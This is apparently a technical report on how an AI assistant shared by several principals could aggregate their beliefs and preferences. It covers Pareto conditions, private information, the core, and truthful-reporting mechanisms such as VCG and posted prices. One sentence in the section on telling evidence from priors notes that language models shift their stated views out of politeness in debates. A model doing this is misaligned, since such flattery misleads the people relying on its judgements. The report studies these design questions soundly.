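This result does not apply to the robot in Critch's theorem because the robot does not value outcomes in a fixed way. It puts more value on Alice having cake when the cake is red than when it is green, although Alice herself does not. The robot has to do this to respect every unanimous preference while still giving weight to both people.

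### Counting agreement only where beliefs agree

Gilboa and colleagues instead weaken the Pareto condition so that it applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too.

They proved that the condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The second part is surprising, because the condition does not mention averaging. But suppose everyone gives some event probability 1/2. They are then all indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if it does not. Society must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event probability 1/2. With a rich enough set of events, requirements like this leave averaging as the only possibility. (The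 theorem allows negative weights, but stronger versions of the condition rule them out.)

With equal weights, the assistant would assign probability 0.5 to the cake being red and would split the cake. It would also reject the duel. One gentleman gains 1 and the other loses 5 whoever wins, so the total is −4 whatever the probabilities are.

An assistant that averages people's beliefs can reach different answers depending on whether it averages before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose Alice gives a probability of 0.9 that the cake is red, Bob gives 0.1, and the assistant gets a hint that is twice as likely if the cake is red. If it averages first, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If it first updates Alice's probability to 0.95 and Bob's to 0.18, the simple average is 0.56. The two methods agree only if the assistant then gives Alice's opinion 63% of the weight, because she thought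 the hint more likely. The better forecaster gains influence, as in Critch's theorem, but only over what the assistant believes and not over whose wishes it serves, which seems much easier to justify.

The restricted condition does not determine how much weight each person's beliefs and utility function get. For groups of three or more, Brandl gives further conditions under which everyone's beliefs get equal weight, and so do their utility functions once each is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One of these conditions, that the rule must treat everyone the same, is easier to accept for people's wishes than for their beliefs, because an assistant may know that one person's forecasts have been far more accurate than another's.

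The restricted condition has two other problems. It does not cover options whose probabilities Alice and Bob dispute, so the assistant could still oppose Alice's bet with the bookmaker. It can also require society to follow a unanimous preference that everyone would give up if they pooled their private information, as *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out.

### Could they all want it if they agreed?

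*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a condition that rejects fewer agreements. It begins with two trades that are mathematically identical. In the first, two people each have an apple and a banana. One likes apples twice as much as bananas, the other has the opposite taste, and they swap. In the second, two people each have a dollar, and they bet on whether the price of oil will be above $100 a barrel in a year. One puts the probability at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. Both trades satisfy the ordinary Pareto condition, but the bettors disagree about oil, so at least one of them must be wrong, which is not true of people whose tastes differ.

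Under their condition, a change counts as an improvement if it passes two tests:

- Everyone it affects prefers it, given their own beliefs.
- There is some single belief under which everyone it affects would still prefer it. Nobody has to hold this belief.

The oil bet fails the second test because people who share a belief cannot all expect to gain from the bet. Any bet between people whose existing wealth does not depend on the outcome fails for the same reason. Choosing the cake bet over an even split also fails, since no value of q makes the bet better for both people.

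Many deals between people who disagree pass both tests. Suppose a computer scientist gives her start-up a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. The start-up would make $10 million if it succeeded and lose the $1 million investment if it failed. An investor who gives it only a 30% chance provides the money in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million and would accept at any probability above 1/6. She risks nothing, so she expects to gain at any probability above zero, and the deal does not depend on their disagreement. Alice's bet with the bookmaker also passes if one counts only the firm's principals, because she is the only principal it affects and her own belief justifies it.

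This condition would suit a shared assistant because the assistant doesn't have to know exactly what people believe. It needs to know what each person wants and that everyone accepts the deal, and it can then calculate whether any shared belief would support the deal.

The condition depends heavily on which states the assistant considers, however. In another example from the same paper, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income. A joint project would leave them with the following instead:

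| State | Abigail | Bart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to go ahead. If only those two states existed, the project would be a bet and would fail the test. But someone who thought all three states equally likely would expect each person to end up with 7/3, so the project passes, even though both Abigail and Bart consider state 3 impossible. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler acknowledge the difficulty. Adding a state in which a deal brings everyone eternal bliss would let any deal people want pass. A rival proposal by Markus Brunnermeier, Alp Simsek and Wei Xiong avoids this by considering only averages of the beliefs people hold. The reply is that if some of those beliefs must be wrong, all of them might be.

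The condition also does not choose between the cake policies. It does not count the bet as an improvement on the even split, or the split as an improvement on the bet, since Alice and Bob both prefer the bet to the split. An assistant would need another reason to choose the split, such as the higher total it gives under any single belief.

### People who are unsure of their probabilities

Few people have beliefs as exact as 90%, and vaguer beliefs can make it easier for an assistant to take everyone into account. Economists often model a vague belief as a range of probabilities and assume the person judges one option at least as good as another only if it is at least as good under every probability in the range. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) studied how to combine such preferences. If Alice's range for a red cake is 40% to 70% and Bob's is 60% to 90%, the assistant can respect all their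 unanimous preferences and give weight to both by using only probabilities from 60% to 70%. If the ranges do not overlap, it has to ignore one of them.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) proves that the problem is worse when people consider some probabilities more plausible than others. The assistant then has to ignore someone unless there is a probability that everyone considers most plausible. If Alice finds 50% most plausible and Bob finds 51%, the assistant cannot respect all their unanimous preferences and give weight to both, even if both think anything from 40% to 60% is almost as plausible. The proof requires options that matter to only one person, like Alice's bet with the bookmaker.

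Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, find a similar problem even when people have the same range. They consider a different rule, which says that if nobody judges X at least as good as Y, society should not either. The rule gives some weight to people who withhold judgement.

In their example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In state A, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in state B the values are swapped. Both think the probability of state A could be anything from 20% to 80%. At 80%, Ann would expect to gain 10 from the reform, so she cannot say that the status quo is at least as good. Bob cannot say so either, because he would expect to gain 10 if the probability were 20%. Under the proposed rule, society cannot say so either. Yet the reform lowers their total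 utility by 40 in either state, so a society that weighted them equally would prefer the status quo.

Ann and Bob's unanimity is spurious even though their beliefs are the same, since they reach the same verdict by thinking of different probabilities from the same range. Kurata and Nakamura prove that under this rule, society can give weight to more than one person's wishes only if all of those people have the same exact probability. Restricting the rule to choices on which people's tastes agree removes the problem. In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), they show that the original rule does not cause this problem when everyone agrees on the probabilities and is unsure only about their own tastes.

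An assistant therefore cannot avoid the earlier impossibility result just by treating its principals' beliefs as rough. It must ignore some of their shared preferences, ignore some principals, or value outcomes differently in different states, as Critch's robot does.

### The case for letting people bet

If the assistant refuses a bet that Alice and Bob both want, it overrides them to meet a standard that neither asked for. Qu proposes another version of the Pareto condition as a way to justify "benevolent paternalism".

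Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, responds to proposals to restrict speculation in financial markets by asking what could justify such interference. Suppose two investors know that they want to trade only because their beliefs differ, and that the trade harms nobody else. They still want to trade even though they know that no single belief would give both of them an expected gain. Duffie finds the ordinary Pareto condition, which would allow the trade, more persuasive than the rules that would stop it, though he is more open to intervention when a gambler has a demonstrable neurological condition.

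Duffie also questions whether beliefs and tastes really differ, since we cannot distinguish them by looking only at people's choices. Bob acts as if a green cake is nine times as likely as a red one. He would make the same choices if he agreed with Alice that red is nine times as likely but valued cake 81 times as much when it is green. Few people would object to his trading on such a taste.

This argument is stronger against a regulator who sees only trades than against an assistant that can talk to its principals. Bob can tell the assistant that he doesn't care about the colour. The assistant can also check his record of forecasts against what happens, which it can't do with his liking for cake.

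The objection to paternalism is harder to answer, but leaving a bet out of the assistant's policy does not stop Alice and Bob from betting with each other. Both can see and limit the stake in a separate bet, whereas shifting weights can keep growing and affect every decision the assistant makes. In the cake example, the robot could split the cake, and they could then stake their halves on a colour, provided the robot kept it hidden from both until they had agreed. Each would still expect 27, so they would lose nothing by betting separately.

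## What if the disagreement comes from private information?

The bet on the cake was worth 27 to each person only because Alice and Bob had different priors and nothing to learn from each other. Suppose instead that both start by giving red and green a 50% chance each, and that each then gets a private glimpse of the cake. Each glimpse shows the true colour 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. (The numbers for this version are this report's own calculation, since Critch and Russell consider only different priors.) Alice sees red and Bob sees green. Based only on their own glimpses, Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, just as before.

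But the two glimpses cancel out. The chance of this pair of glimpses is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the cake is red and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if it is green, so anyone who knew about both would put red at 50%.

| | Different priors | Private glimpses |
|---|---|---|
| Reported probabilities of red | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Probabilities after each hears the other | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Value of the bet to each | 27 | 15 |
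| Value of an even split to each | 20 | 20 |

The glimpses conflict 18% of the time. A robot that settles a bet whenever the reports conflict, and otherwise splits the cake, gives each person 0.82 × 20 + 0.18 × 15 = 19.1 on average. A robot that always splits the cake gives each person 20.

A robot that sees only the reported probabilities cannot tell which column of the table applies, so it cannot know which policy is right. Critch's theorem about shifting weights avoids the problem by assuming that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's posteriors. If their disagreement came from private glimpses, they could not learn each other's posteriors and still keep their own, because hearing 10% from Bob would move Alice to 50%.

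Many disagreements probably come from both different priors and private evidence. Suppose Alice's prior odds on red are 3 to 1 and her evidence triples them to 9 to 1, while Bob's prior and evidence are equally strong against red. If they pool their evidence, it cancels out, leaving Alice at 75% on red and Bob at 25%. The bet is then worth 22.5 to each, so they both still want it. If the prior odds were only 2 to 1, the bet would be worth 20, the same as the split. The robot therefore needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from evidence.

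### Telling evidence from priors

The robot can test whether private information explains the disagreement by asking Alice and Bob why they believe what they do. If both describe something they glimpsed, the robot can combine the two observations. If neither has seen anything, they have different priors.

This test fails when people cannot put their evidence into words. A buyer with twenty years of experience may have good reason to distrust a supplier but be unable to list the cases behind that distrust, so it will look like a prior. The test can also mistake a prior for private information, because someone with a strong prior can usually find a few facts to support it. People may also disagree about how reliable the evidence is. If Alice and Bob each think that their own glimpse is 90% reliable and that the other's is no better than a coin toss, they can tell each other everything they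 saw and remain at 90% and 10%. Both then want the bet because they have different priors about whose glimpse is reliable.

The robot could also ask each person how they would revise their estimate on hearing the other's. For example, it could ask Alice what she would think if Bob, before hearing from her, had put red at 10%. If she believes he has independent evidence as good as hers, she should answer 50%. If she thinks he only started from a different view, she should answer 90%. This test doesn't require Bob to explain his evidence.

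But Alice might refuse to move because she doubts Bob's reasoning, even though his evidence is good. She might also have seen everything he saw and more, in which case she is right not to move and he should move to her number. And some people move out of politeness, as language models often do in debates, and this makes a difference in priors look like a difference in evidence.

Both tests depend on honest answers. Alice would gain most from the bet if she had secretly inspected the cake, so she would have a reason to pass off her knowledge as a hunch.

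A record of past cakes is harder to fake. If Alice and Bob each got a private glimpse of every cake, they would disagree about only 18% of them, and each would be right about 90%. If Alice says 90% and Bob says 10% every time, their opinions don't depend on the cakes, and at least one of them is badly calibrated. But a record doesn't help with a question that comes up only once.

When the tests are inconclusive, splitting the cake is the safer choice. If Alice and Bob really have different priors, each expects 7 less from the split than from the bet, but no single belief supports both estimates. If they have private glimpses, the bet leaves each of them 5 worse off than the split, by an estimate both would accept. They can still bet separately, and each would then have a reason to ask why the other is willing, as in the no-trade theorem.

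### Paying for information

Critch recognises that the theorem does not cover private information and calls this gap "information trade". If Alice knows that Bob has seen things she has not, she will want to use what he knows before she chooses a policy.

Ignoring the gap could leave Alice with almost no influence. Suppose Bob has privately learned which of the firm's next ten deliveries will be late, while Alice gives each a 50% chance of being late. By the time all ten have arrived, his weight relative to hers will have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Alice accepted the policy thinking it was a bet between two opinions, unaware that Bob already knew the outcomes.

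Critch suggests that Alice might give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's information, and leaves open how they would agree on how much. Neither person needs to give up weight for the two glimpses, because sharing them saves both from a bad bet. The amount matters when Bob can use his information at Alice's expense, but it is hard to set because she can estimate the value of a source only if she has some idea how reliable it is.

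Critch also sketches a way to combine the principals' beliefs. Each person states their posterior as a function of the other's, and Critch uses a fixed-point theorem to find a stable pair, in which each number is what that person would believe after hearing the other's. For example, suppose Alice starts at 90% and Bob at 10%, and each would move to the midpoint between their starting number and the other's final one. The only stable pair is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. The bet would then be worth 19 to each, so they should split the cake.

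Critch warns that many questions arise when there is more than one stable pair. In the example of the two glimpses, if Alice and Bob trust each other completely, each should adopt the other's final estimate, because it already takes account of everything they have both seen. Any shared number is then stable. They could both be at 50%, but equally at 10% or 99%, and the functions don't determine which number is right.

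Asking how each would respond to the other's *initial* estimate solves the problem in this case. The answer is 50% for both Alice and Bob, and nobody has to look for a fixed point. But this works only when the initial estimates reveal the evidence behind them. The two people who each tossed a coin said 1/2 whatever they saw, so their estimates did not reveal their evidence.

### When is a policy Pareto optimal?

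Betting whenever the glimpses conflict is worse for both people than always splitting the cake, whether judged ex ante or at the interim stage. Alice still expects 19.1 after she sees red, because she knows there is an 18% chance that Bob has seen green. Ex post, however, the bet is Pareto optimal, because once the robot has given Alice the whole cake, it cannot give Bob any without taking some from her. A guarantee that covers only the ex post stage would therefore allow the bad bet.

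*Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) distinguishes six meanings of efficiency. A rule can be judged at any of the three stages, against either all feasible rules or only those that give people a reason to report honestly. The stages are easier to compare if honesty is not a problem, for instance because everyone's information will become public before a contract is carried out.

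*The Core of Economies with Asymmetric Information* (Lee and Volij, 1997) reproduces an example by the economist Robert Wilson that separates the stages. Three people, here called Alice, Bob and Carol, have 9 units of income between them, and the states a, b and c are equally likely. Alice can recognise state a but cannot tell b from c. Bob can recognise only b, and Carol only c. Each has logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their income always adds the same amount of satisfaction, so they dislike risk. The table adds equal shares to the two arrangements in the original example.

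| Arrangement | Incomes in a | Incomes in b | Incomes in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 5, 3, 1 | 1, 5, 3 | 3, 1, 5 |
| Partial insurance | 5, 2, 2 | 2, 5, 2 | 2, 2, 5 |
| Equal shares | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

Before anyone receives private information, everyone prefers equal shares. Having no contract is worth as much to each person as a guaranteed income of 2.47, partial insurance is worth 2.71, and equal shares are worth 3.

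At the interim stage, the person who recognises the state knows that she has 5 and refuses to drop to 3. The other two each face an even chance of 3 or 1, which is worth 1.73 to them, so they would prefer a certain 2. Partial insurance gives them 2 and leaves the informed person with 5. Partial insurance is therefore better than no contract, and there is no further change that all three would accept. Ex post, any change reduces somebody's income, so even having no contract is Pareto optimal.

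An assistant that promises ex ante optimality therefore promises the most, but sharing information too early can make that promise impossible to keep. If the assistant announced the state before the three had signed a contract, they would be left without one. As Wilson (1978) noted in *Information, Efficiency, and the Core of an Economy*, restricting communication before people pool their information preserves their opportunities for insurance. Pooling evidence is still a good way to settle factual questions, but the principals should first agree how to share the gains and losses that depend on the answer.

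An assistant can apply the interim standard without knowing anyone's private information. Kamishiro, Vohra and Serrano (2022), in *Signaling, Screening, and Core Stability*, explain that an outsider can check that one arrangement is better for everyone exactly when this is common knowledge among the people involved. In Wilson's example, it is common knowledge that partial insurance hurts nobody and helps two of the three, so an assistant could recommend it before hearing from any of them. *Common Certainty and Efficiency with Incomplete Information* extends this kind of test to people whose beliefs do not come from a prior, so the interim standard still makes sense for principals who never had an ex ante stage.

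### Rules that people abandon once they are informed

Holmstrom and Myerson found an example of an efficient rule that everyone would still vote to replace after learning their private information. They call a rule durable if it can survive such a vote.

The following example shows how a rule can fail this test. An assistant must choose plan A, B or C for the firm. Alice is either cautious or bold, and Bob is either relaxed or anxious. Each possibility has a 50% chance, and only the person concerned knows which is true.

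| Plan | Cautious Alice | Bold Alice | Relaxed Bob | Anxious Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 0 | −8 |

The assistant asks both people what they are like and follows this rule:

| | Relaxed Bob | Anxious Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious Alice** | A | B |
| **Bold Alice** | C | B |

The assistant chooses B for a cautious Alice and an anxious Bob, although both would prefer A, because this keeps Bob honest. A relaxed Bob expects 1 whether he tells the truth or claims to be anxious. If the assistant chose A for that pair, he would expect 1.5 from lying. The rule gives Alice and Bob an average total of 5, and no rule that keeps both honest gives them more.

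Now suppose Alice is cautious and, before anyone reports, somebody proposes simply choosing A. Alice would get 2 instead of the 1.5 she expected from the rule, and Bob would get 2 instead of 1, whichever type he is. He may realise that only a cautious Alice would agree, but that gives him no reason to object, so they drop the rule.

A bold Alice would refuse, because she expects 6.5 from the rule and would get nothing from A. But her refusal reveals that she is bold, and a relaxed Bob will then claim to be anxious to avoid C. So merely allowing the proposal undermines the rule in both cases. A simpler rule, which chooses A for a cautious Alice and B for a bold one, would survive this particular proposal because it doesn't rely on any information from Bob. But it lowers the average total to 4.5.

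Holmstrom and Myerson proved that efficient, durable rules exist. An assistant's designers can look for one, or they can have the principals commit to a rule before learning their private information. Crawford (1985), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, studies how much the timing of that commitment matters. Principals who already have private information when they first approach the assistant can't use the second option.

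It can also matter who proposes a change. One example by Kamishiro and colleagues works like a swap of gloves. Bob has two left gloves. Alice has either a pair or two right gloves, and only she knows which. If she has two right gloves, the proposed swap gives each of them a pair. If she has a pair, she loses it and he still has nothing he can wear.

If Alice has to propose the swap, she and Bob may miss a good trade. Bob might refuse because he suspects that she has a pair, and if she expects him to refuse, she never makes the offer. His suspicion is odd, since she would have no reason to offer the swap if she had a pair, but the usual definition of equilibrium allows it. If Bob proposes the swap, then in the only equilibrium, Alice accepts exactly when it helps them both. An assistant could get the same result by proposing the swap to Bob first and then to Alice.

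### Could some of the principals leave?

Principals who share an assistant can also leave it, alone or in groups that set up their own. Economists say an arrangement is in the core if no person or group could do better by leaving with what they own. Private information complicates this definition, because whether people expect to do better depends on what they tell one another before they leave.

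Wilson proposed two versions of the core. An arrangement is in the coarse core if no group has common knowledge that all its members would gain by leaving. It is in the fine core if no group could find a reason to leave even when its members can share their information. Sharing gives groups more ways to object, so every arrangement in the fine core is also in the coarse core.

The example with three incomes shows how different the two can be. Partial insurance is in the coarse core. But suppose the state is a, and Alice and Bob share their information. They discover that they own 8 units between them and that the contract gives them only 7. They can leave Carol out and split the 8 units, with 5.5 for Alice and 2.5 for Bob.

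Every other arrangement fails as well. In state a, Alice and Bob together own 8 units, Alice and Carol own 6, and Bob and Carol own 4. The only way to give every pair at least that much is to give each person what they already own, and the same is true in the other two states. So having no contract is the only arrangement that could survive when people share information. But before sharing anything, all three would prefer, for example, a contract that pays 5.2 to whoever recognises the state and 1.9 to each of the others. The fine core is therefore empty.

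Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, argue that both versions go too far. The coarse core assumes people learn nothing from each other when they form a group, and the fine core assumes they believe claims nobody can check. Dutta and Vohra count a claim as credible if the person making it would want the new arrangement when the claim is true and not otherwise. Alice's offer to swap gloves meets this standard, because the swap would leave her worse off unless she had two right gloves.

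They also report that when nobody can verify the information later, even the coarse core can be empty for three people, although with two people it is nonempty in well-behaved cases. Adding a third principal can therefore make it harder to keep everyone using a shared assistant.

People may reveal enough to break up an arrangement without deliberately sharing anything. In *Information Transmission in Coalitional Voting Games*, Serrano and Vohra (2005) imagine a group that votes on whether to leave an arrangement and leaves only if everyone votes yes. A member's vote matters only when all the others vote yes, so members consider what they could infer from those votes. They proved that if information becomes verifiable later, the arrangements that survive every such vote are those in the fine core. Wilson's example has no such arrangements, so Alice, Bob and Carol can rely on their insurance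 only if they give up the right to leave before they learn anything about the state.

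## Can an AI get people to report truthfully?

Most of the procedures described so far work only if people tell the assistant the truth about what they know and want. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reports into a decision and perhaps payments. It is incentive compatible if honest reporting is each person's best choice. Theorists use three versions of this condition, which differ in how much people need to know about each other:

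- **Dominant-strategy:** honesty is best for each person whatever the others report.
- **Ex post:** honesty is best for each person whatever the others know, as long as they report it honestly.
- **Bayesian:** honesty is best on average, given each person's beliefs about the others, as long as they report honestly.

Under the dominant-strategy version, Alice needs no beliefs about Bob. Under the ex post version, she only has to expect him to be honest. Under the Bayesian version, she must also have the beliefs the designer attributed to her, which designers usually take from a common prior.

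### Why designers can concentrate on honest reports

Suppose Bob has reserved the assistant for tomorrow morning and Alice wants his slot. The slot is worth v to her, and giving it up would cost him c. Each knows only their own number. The two numbers are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 (in thousands of dollars, say). All of this is common knowledge.

Alice and Bob could each name a price and trade at the midpoint if hers is higher. Both would shade their prices, Alice downward and Bob upward. The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which Alice offers 2v/3 + 1/12 and Bob asks for 2c/3 + 1/4. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, she offers 0.62, he asks for 0.45, and they trade at 0.53.

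The assistant could do the shading for them by asking for v and c, working out the two prices, and applying the same rule. Neither person would gain by lying to the assistant, because lying would have the same effect as playing a worse strategy in the original game. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, use this argument to explain the revelation principle: whatever people achieve in an equilibrium of any procedure, they can also achieve in a mechanism where they report honestly. So if no mechanism with honest reporting can achieve a goal, no form of haggling, voting or bidding can achieve it in equilibrium either.

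The assistant has to know what people believe before it can shade their reports for them. Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, point out that the honest version of a procedure generally changes with the prior, even though the original's rules stay the same. Suppose Alice becomes convinced that giving up the slot would cost Bob nothing. She then expects to get the slot for 0.43 if she honestly reports 0.8, but for 0.25 if she reports 0.25, so she lies. If Bob's cost is really 0.3, her lie prevents a trade worth 0.5.

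### Choosing without payments

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol vote on three suppliers, A, B and C, and the assistant breaks ties at random. Alice values A at 0.55, B at 0.40 and C at 0.05. She expects Bob to vote for B and Carol to vote for C. If she voted honestly for A, the result would be a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, whereas if she voted for B, it would win and she would get 0.40.

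Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three outcomes are possible and people may rank them in any order, the only voting rule without chance that always makes honesty each person's best strategy is one that lets a single person decide. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) applies the theorem to robots that learn from several people's behaviour. Such behaviour works like a vote when it has little direct effect on those people.

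Adding chance to the rule helps only a little. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a randomized rule under which no one gains by lying must be a lottery over rules that either put one person in charge or allow only two outcomes. For example, the assistant could pick one person at random and do what that person wants. This treats everyone equally, but it misses compromises. If Alice values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Bob values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the middle option has the highest total value, but neither of them would choose it.

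The assistant can do better if it knows something about what people might want. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol must agree on a budget, and each has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The assistant can choose the middle one of their three favourites. If these are $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 respectively, it chooses $20,000, and Carol gains nothing by claiming to want $100,000. But many tasks have several good solutions with bad ones in between, and then someone may gain by misreporting what they want.

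### Choosing with payments

An assistant can more easily get people to report honestly if it can charge them for the effects of their reports. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, the assistant picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person the total reported value that the others lose because of that person's report.

In the dispute over the supplier, switching would cost Alice's department $30,000 and save Bob's $40,000 on average. Suppose no one outside a department knows its figure. If both are honest, the assistant switches and Bob pays $30,000, the loss he causes Alice. If switching were worth only $20,000 to him, exaggerating to get the switch would make him pay $30,000 for it. Honesty is best for Bob whatever Alice reports, so his beliefs about her don't matter.

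But the assistant can't give Alice the $30,000 as compensation, because she would then have a reason to claim a cost of $39,000. The money has to leave the group, so the budget doesn't balance. In other cases the assistant must add money. For the time slot, VCG charges Alice c and pays Bob v, so whenever they trade, someone else has to supply the difference.

Making honesty the best choice helps only if people can see that it is the best choice. Feffer and Tokarski describe an experiment with second-price auctions, a form of VCG in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. People did substantially better when the experimenters told them that their bids would set the price at which they dropped out of a simulated auction with a rising price.

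Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found a way to balance the budget by charging each person for the *average* effect of their report on the others, calculated from the common prior. For the time slot, Alice pays Bob v²/2, the average cost of her report to him, and Bob pays Alice c²/2, the average cost of his report to her. Alice also pays Bob a fixed 1/4 to split the gains evenly. Her report doesn't affect what Bob pays her, so receiving his money gives her no reason to lie.

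These averages are right only if people have the beliefs that the assistant assumed. Suppose Alice values the slot at 0.2 but thinks Bob's cost is between 0 and 1/2, not between 0 and 1. She expects each increase in her report to raise her chance of getting the slot by twice as much as the assistant assumed. Her best report is therefore 0.4, and she will sometimes get the slot when Bob needs it more.

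The mechanism can also leave people worse off than if they had stayed out. If Alice has no use for the slot, she expects to lose 1/12, and she expects some loss whenever v is below about 0.41. Both people would accept the mechanism ex ante, before they learn their own values, because each then expects to gain 1/12. At the interim stage, when each knows only their own value, some would refuse.

### How much do honest trades cost?

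Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism can simultaneously get a buyer and a seller to report truthfully, make every worthwhile trade, let people stay out if they expect to lose, and run without a subsidy. Their result holds when the buyer's value and the seller's cost can lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges.

The time slot example shows why. If the assistant makes every trade in which v exceeds c, the average gain, counting zero when there is no trade, is 1/6. If Alice's value is v, she gets the slot with probability v. In an honest mechanism, a small increase in her value must raise her expected gain by the size of the increase times v, or she would do better to report a slightly different number. These increases add up to v²/2 as her value goes from 0 to v, so she must expect to gain at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all her possible values. The same calculation for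 Bob gives another 1/6. Together they must gain at least 1/3 on average, but their trades create only 1/6, so a subsidy has to supply the other 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best voluntary mechanism allows trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, or 84% of the maximum. Chatterjee and Samuelson's haggling already achieves this.

A simpler mechanism does nearly as well. The assistant announces a price of 1/2, and Alice and Bob trade if both accept. They trade a quarter of the time, when v is above 1/2 and c is below it, and each trade produces an average gain of 1/2. The average gain overall, counting the times they don't trade, is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. Alice only has to compare the price with her own value, so her beliefs about Bob don't matter.

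| Mechanism | Average total gain | Beliefs needed for honesty | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1/6 | None | Needs an average subsidy of 1/6 |
| D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet | 1/6 | Common prior | Some people expect to lose |
| Trade if v is at least c + 1/4 | 9/64 | Common prior | Misses 16% of the gains |
| Posted price of 1/2 | 1/8 | None | Misses 25% of the gains |

*Robust Trading Mechanisms* (Hagerty and Rogerson, 1987) proves that posted prices are essentially the only trading mechanisms in which each trader has a dominant strategy, assuming that trade is voluntary and the seller receives everything the buyer pays. *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends the result to several goods for mechanisms that don't use randomness. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) shows that an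 assistant allowed to keep some of the buyer's payment can produce larger gains than any posted price.

Posted prices also suit people who reason only a limited number of steps about each other. *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015) shows that the revelation principle fails for such traders. If the designer can't tell how many steps each trader takes, only posted prices drawn at random get them to report truthfully.

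In this example, using a posted price instead of relying on a common prior loses about 11% of the achievable gains, which seems an acceptable loss for an assistant that doesn't know what its users believe about each other. The designer still needs some idea of people's values to choose a good price. If the slot were always worth more than 1/2 to both people, they would report truthfully at a price of 1/2 but never trade.

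The designer's own interests matter more than the choice between these two mechanisms. Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out that a profit-maximising broker would arrange a trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/2, charging Alice c + 1/2 and paying Bob v − 1/2. Alice and Bob would still report truthfully, but the average gain would fall to 1/12, and the broker would keep half of that. An AI provider that relied on commission for its income would have the same incentive to restrict trade.

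### Making people bet on each other's reports

In these trades, Alice and Bob gain from their private information because the assistant has to give them a reason to reveal it. Economists call this gain an information rent. In *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, Cremer and McLean (1988) found that a seller can often avoid paying it when bidders have information about each other.

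In *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, Neeman (2004) explains the method with a shared purchase. Suppose Alice and Bob are considering a $90 upgrade to their assistant. Each is equally likely to value it at $100 or at nothing, and contributions are voluntary.

If Alice's and Bob's values are independent, the assistant can't raise enough money to buy the upgrade every time it is worth buying. If Alice values the upgrade, she could claim not to and still get it half the time, because Bob may want it. So she will report honestly only if she pays at most $50. Since she values the upgrade only half the time, the assistant can collect at most $25 from her on average, and the same from Bob, for a total of $50. But there is a three-quarters chance that at least one of them values it, so the average cost would be $67.50.

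Now suppose their values are correlated, so that each thinks the other has the same value as they do with probability 2/3. The assistant can attach a bet to each report:

| Alice's report | If Bob values the upgrade | If Bob does not |
|---|---|---|
| "I value it" | She receives $100 | She pays $200 |
| "I don't value it" | She pays $200 | She receives $100 |

If Alice is honest, the bet costs her nothing on average, because 2/3 × 100 = 1/3 × 200. If she lies, she expects to lose $100 on it. Lying when she values the upgrade would get it for her free with probability 2/3, but that is worth only $67, less than she expects to lose. So both people tell the truth, and the assistant can charge the full $100 to each person who values the upgrade. It collects $100 on average against an average cost of $60, and neither person earns an information rent.

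The bets have to be much larger when the correlation is weak. If each thought there was a 51% chance that the other had the same value, Alice would have to receive $2,450 when their reports matched and pay $2,550 when they differed for lying to cost her $100 on average. Few people would accept such a bet over a $100 benefit, and some couldn't pay. The bets also encourage collusion. If only one of them values the upgrade, honest reports would cost them $200 each, but if they agreed to give the same answer, the assistant would pay them $100 each.

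Truthful reporting also depends on the common prior. Suppose Alice values the upgrade but thinks there is only a 40% chance that Bob does. She then expects to lose $80 if she is honest and to gain $20 if she lies.

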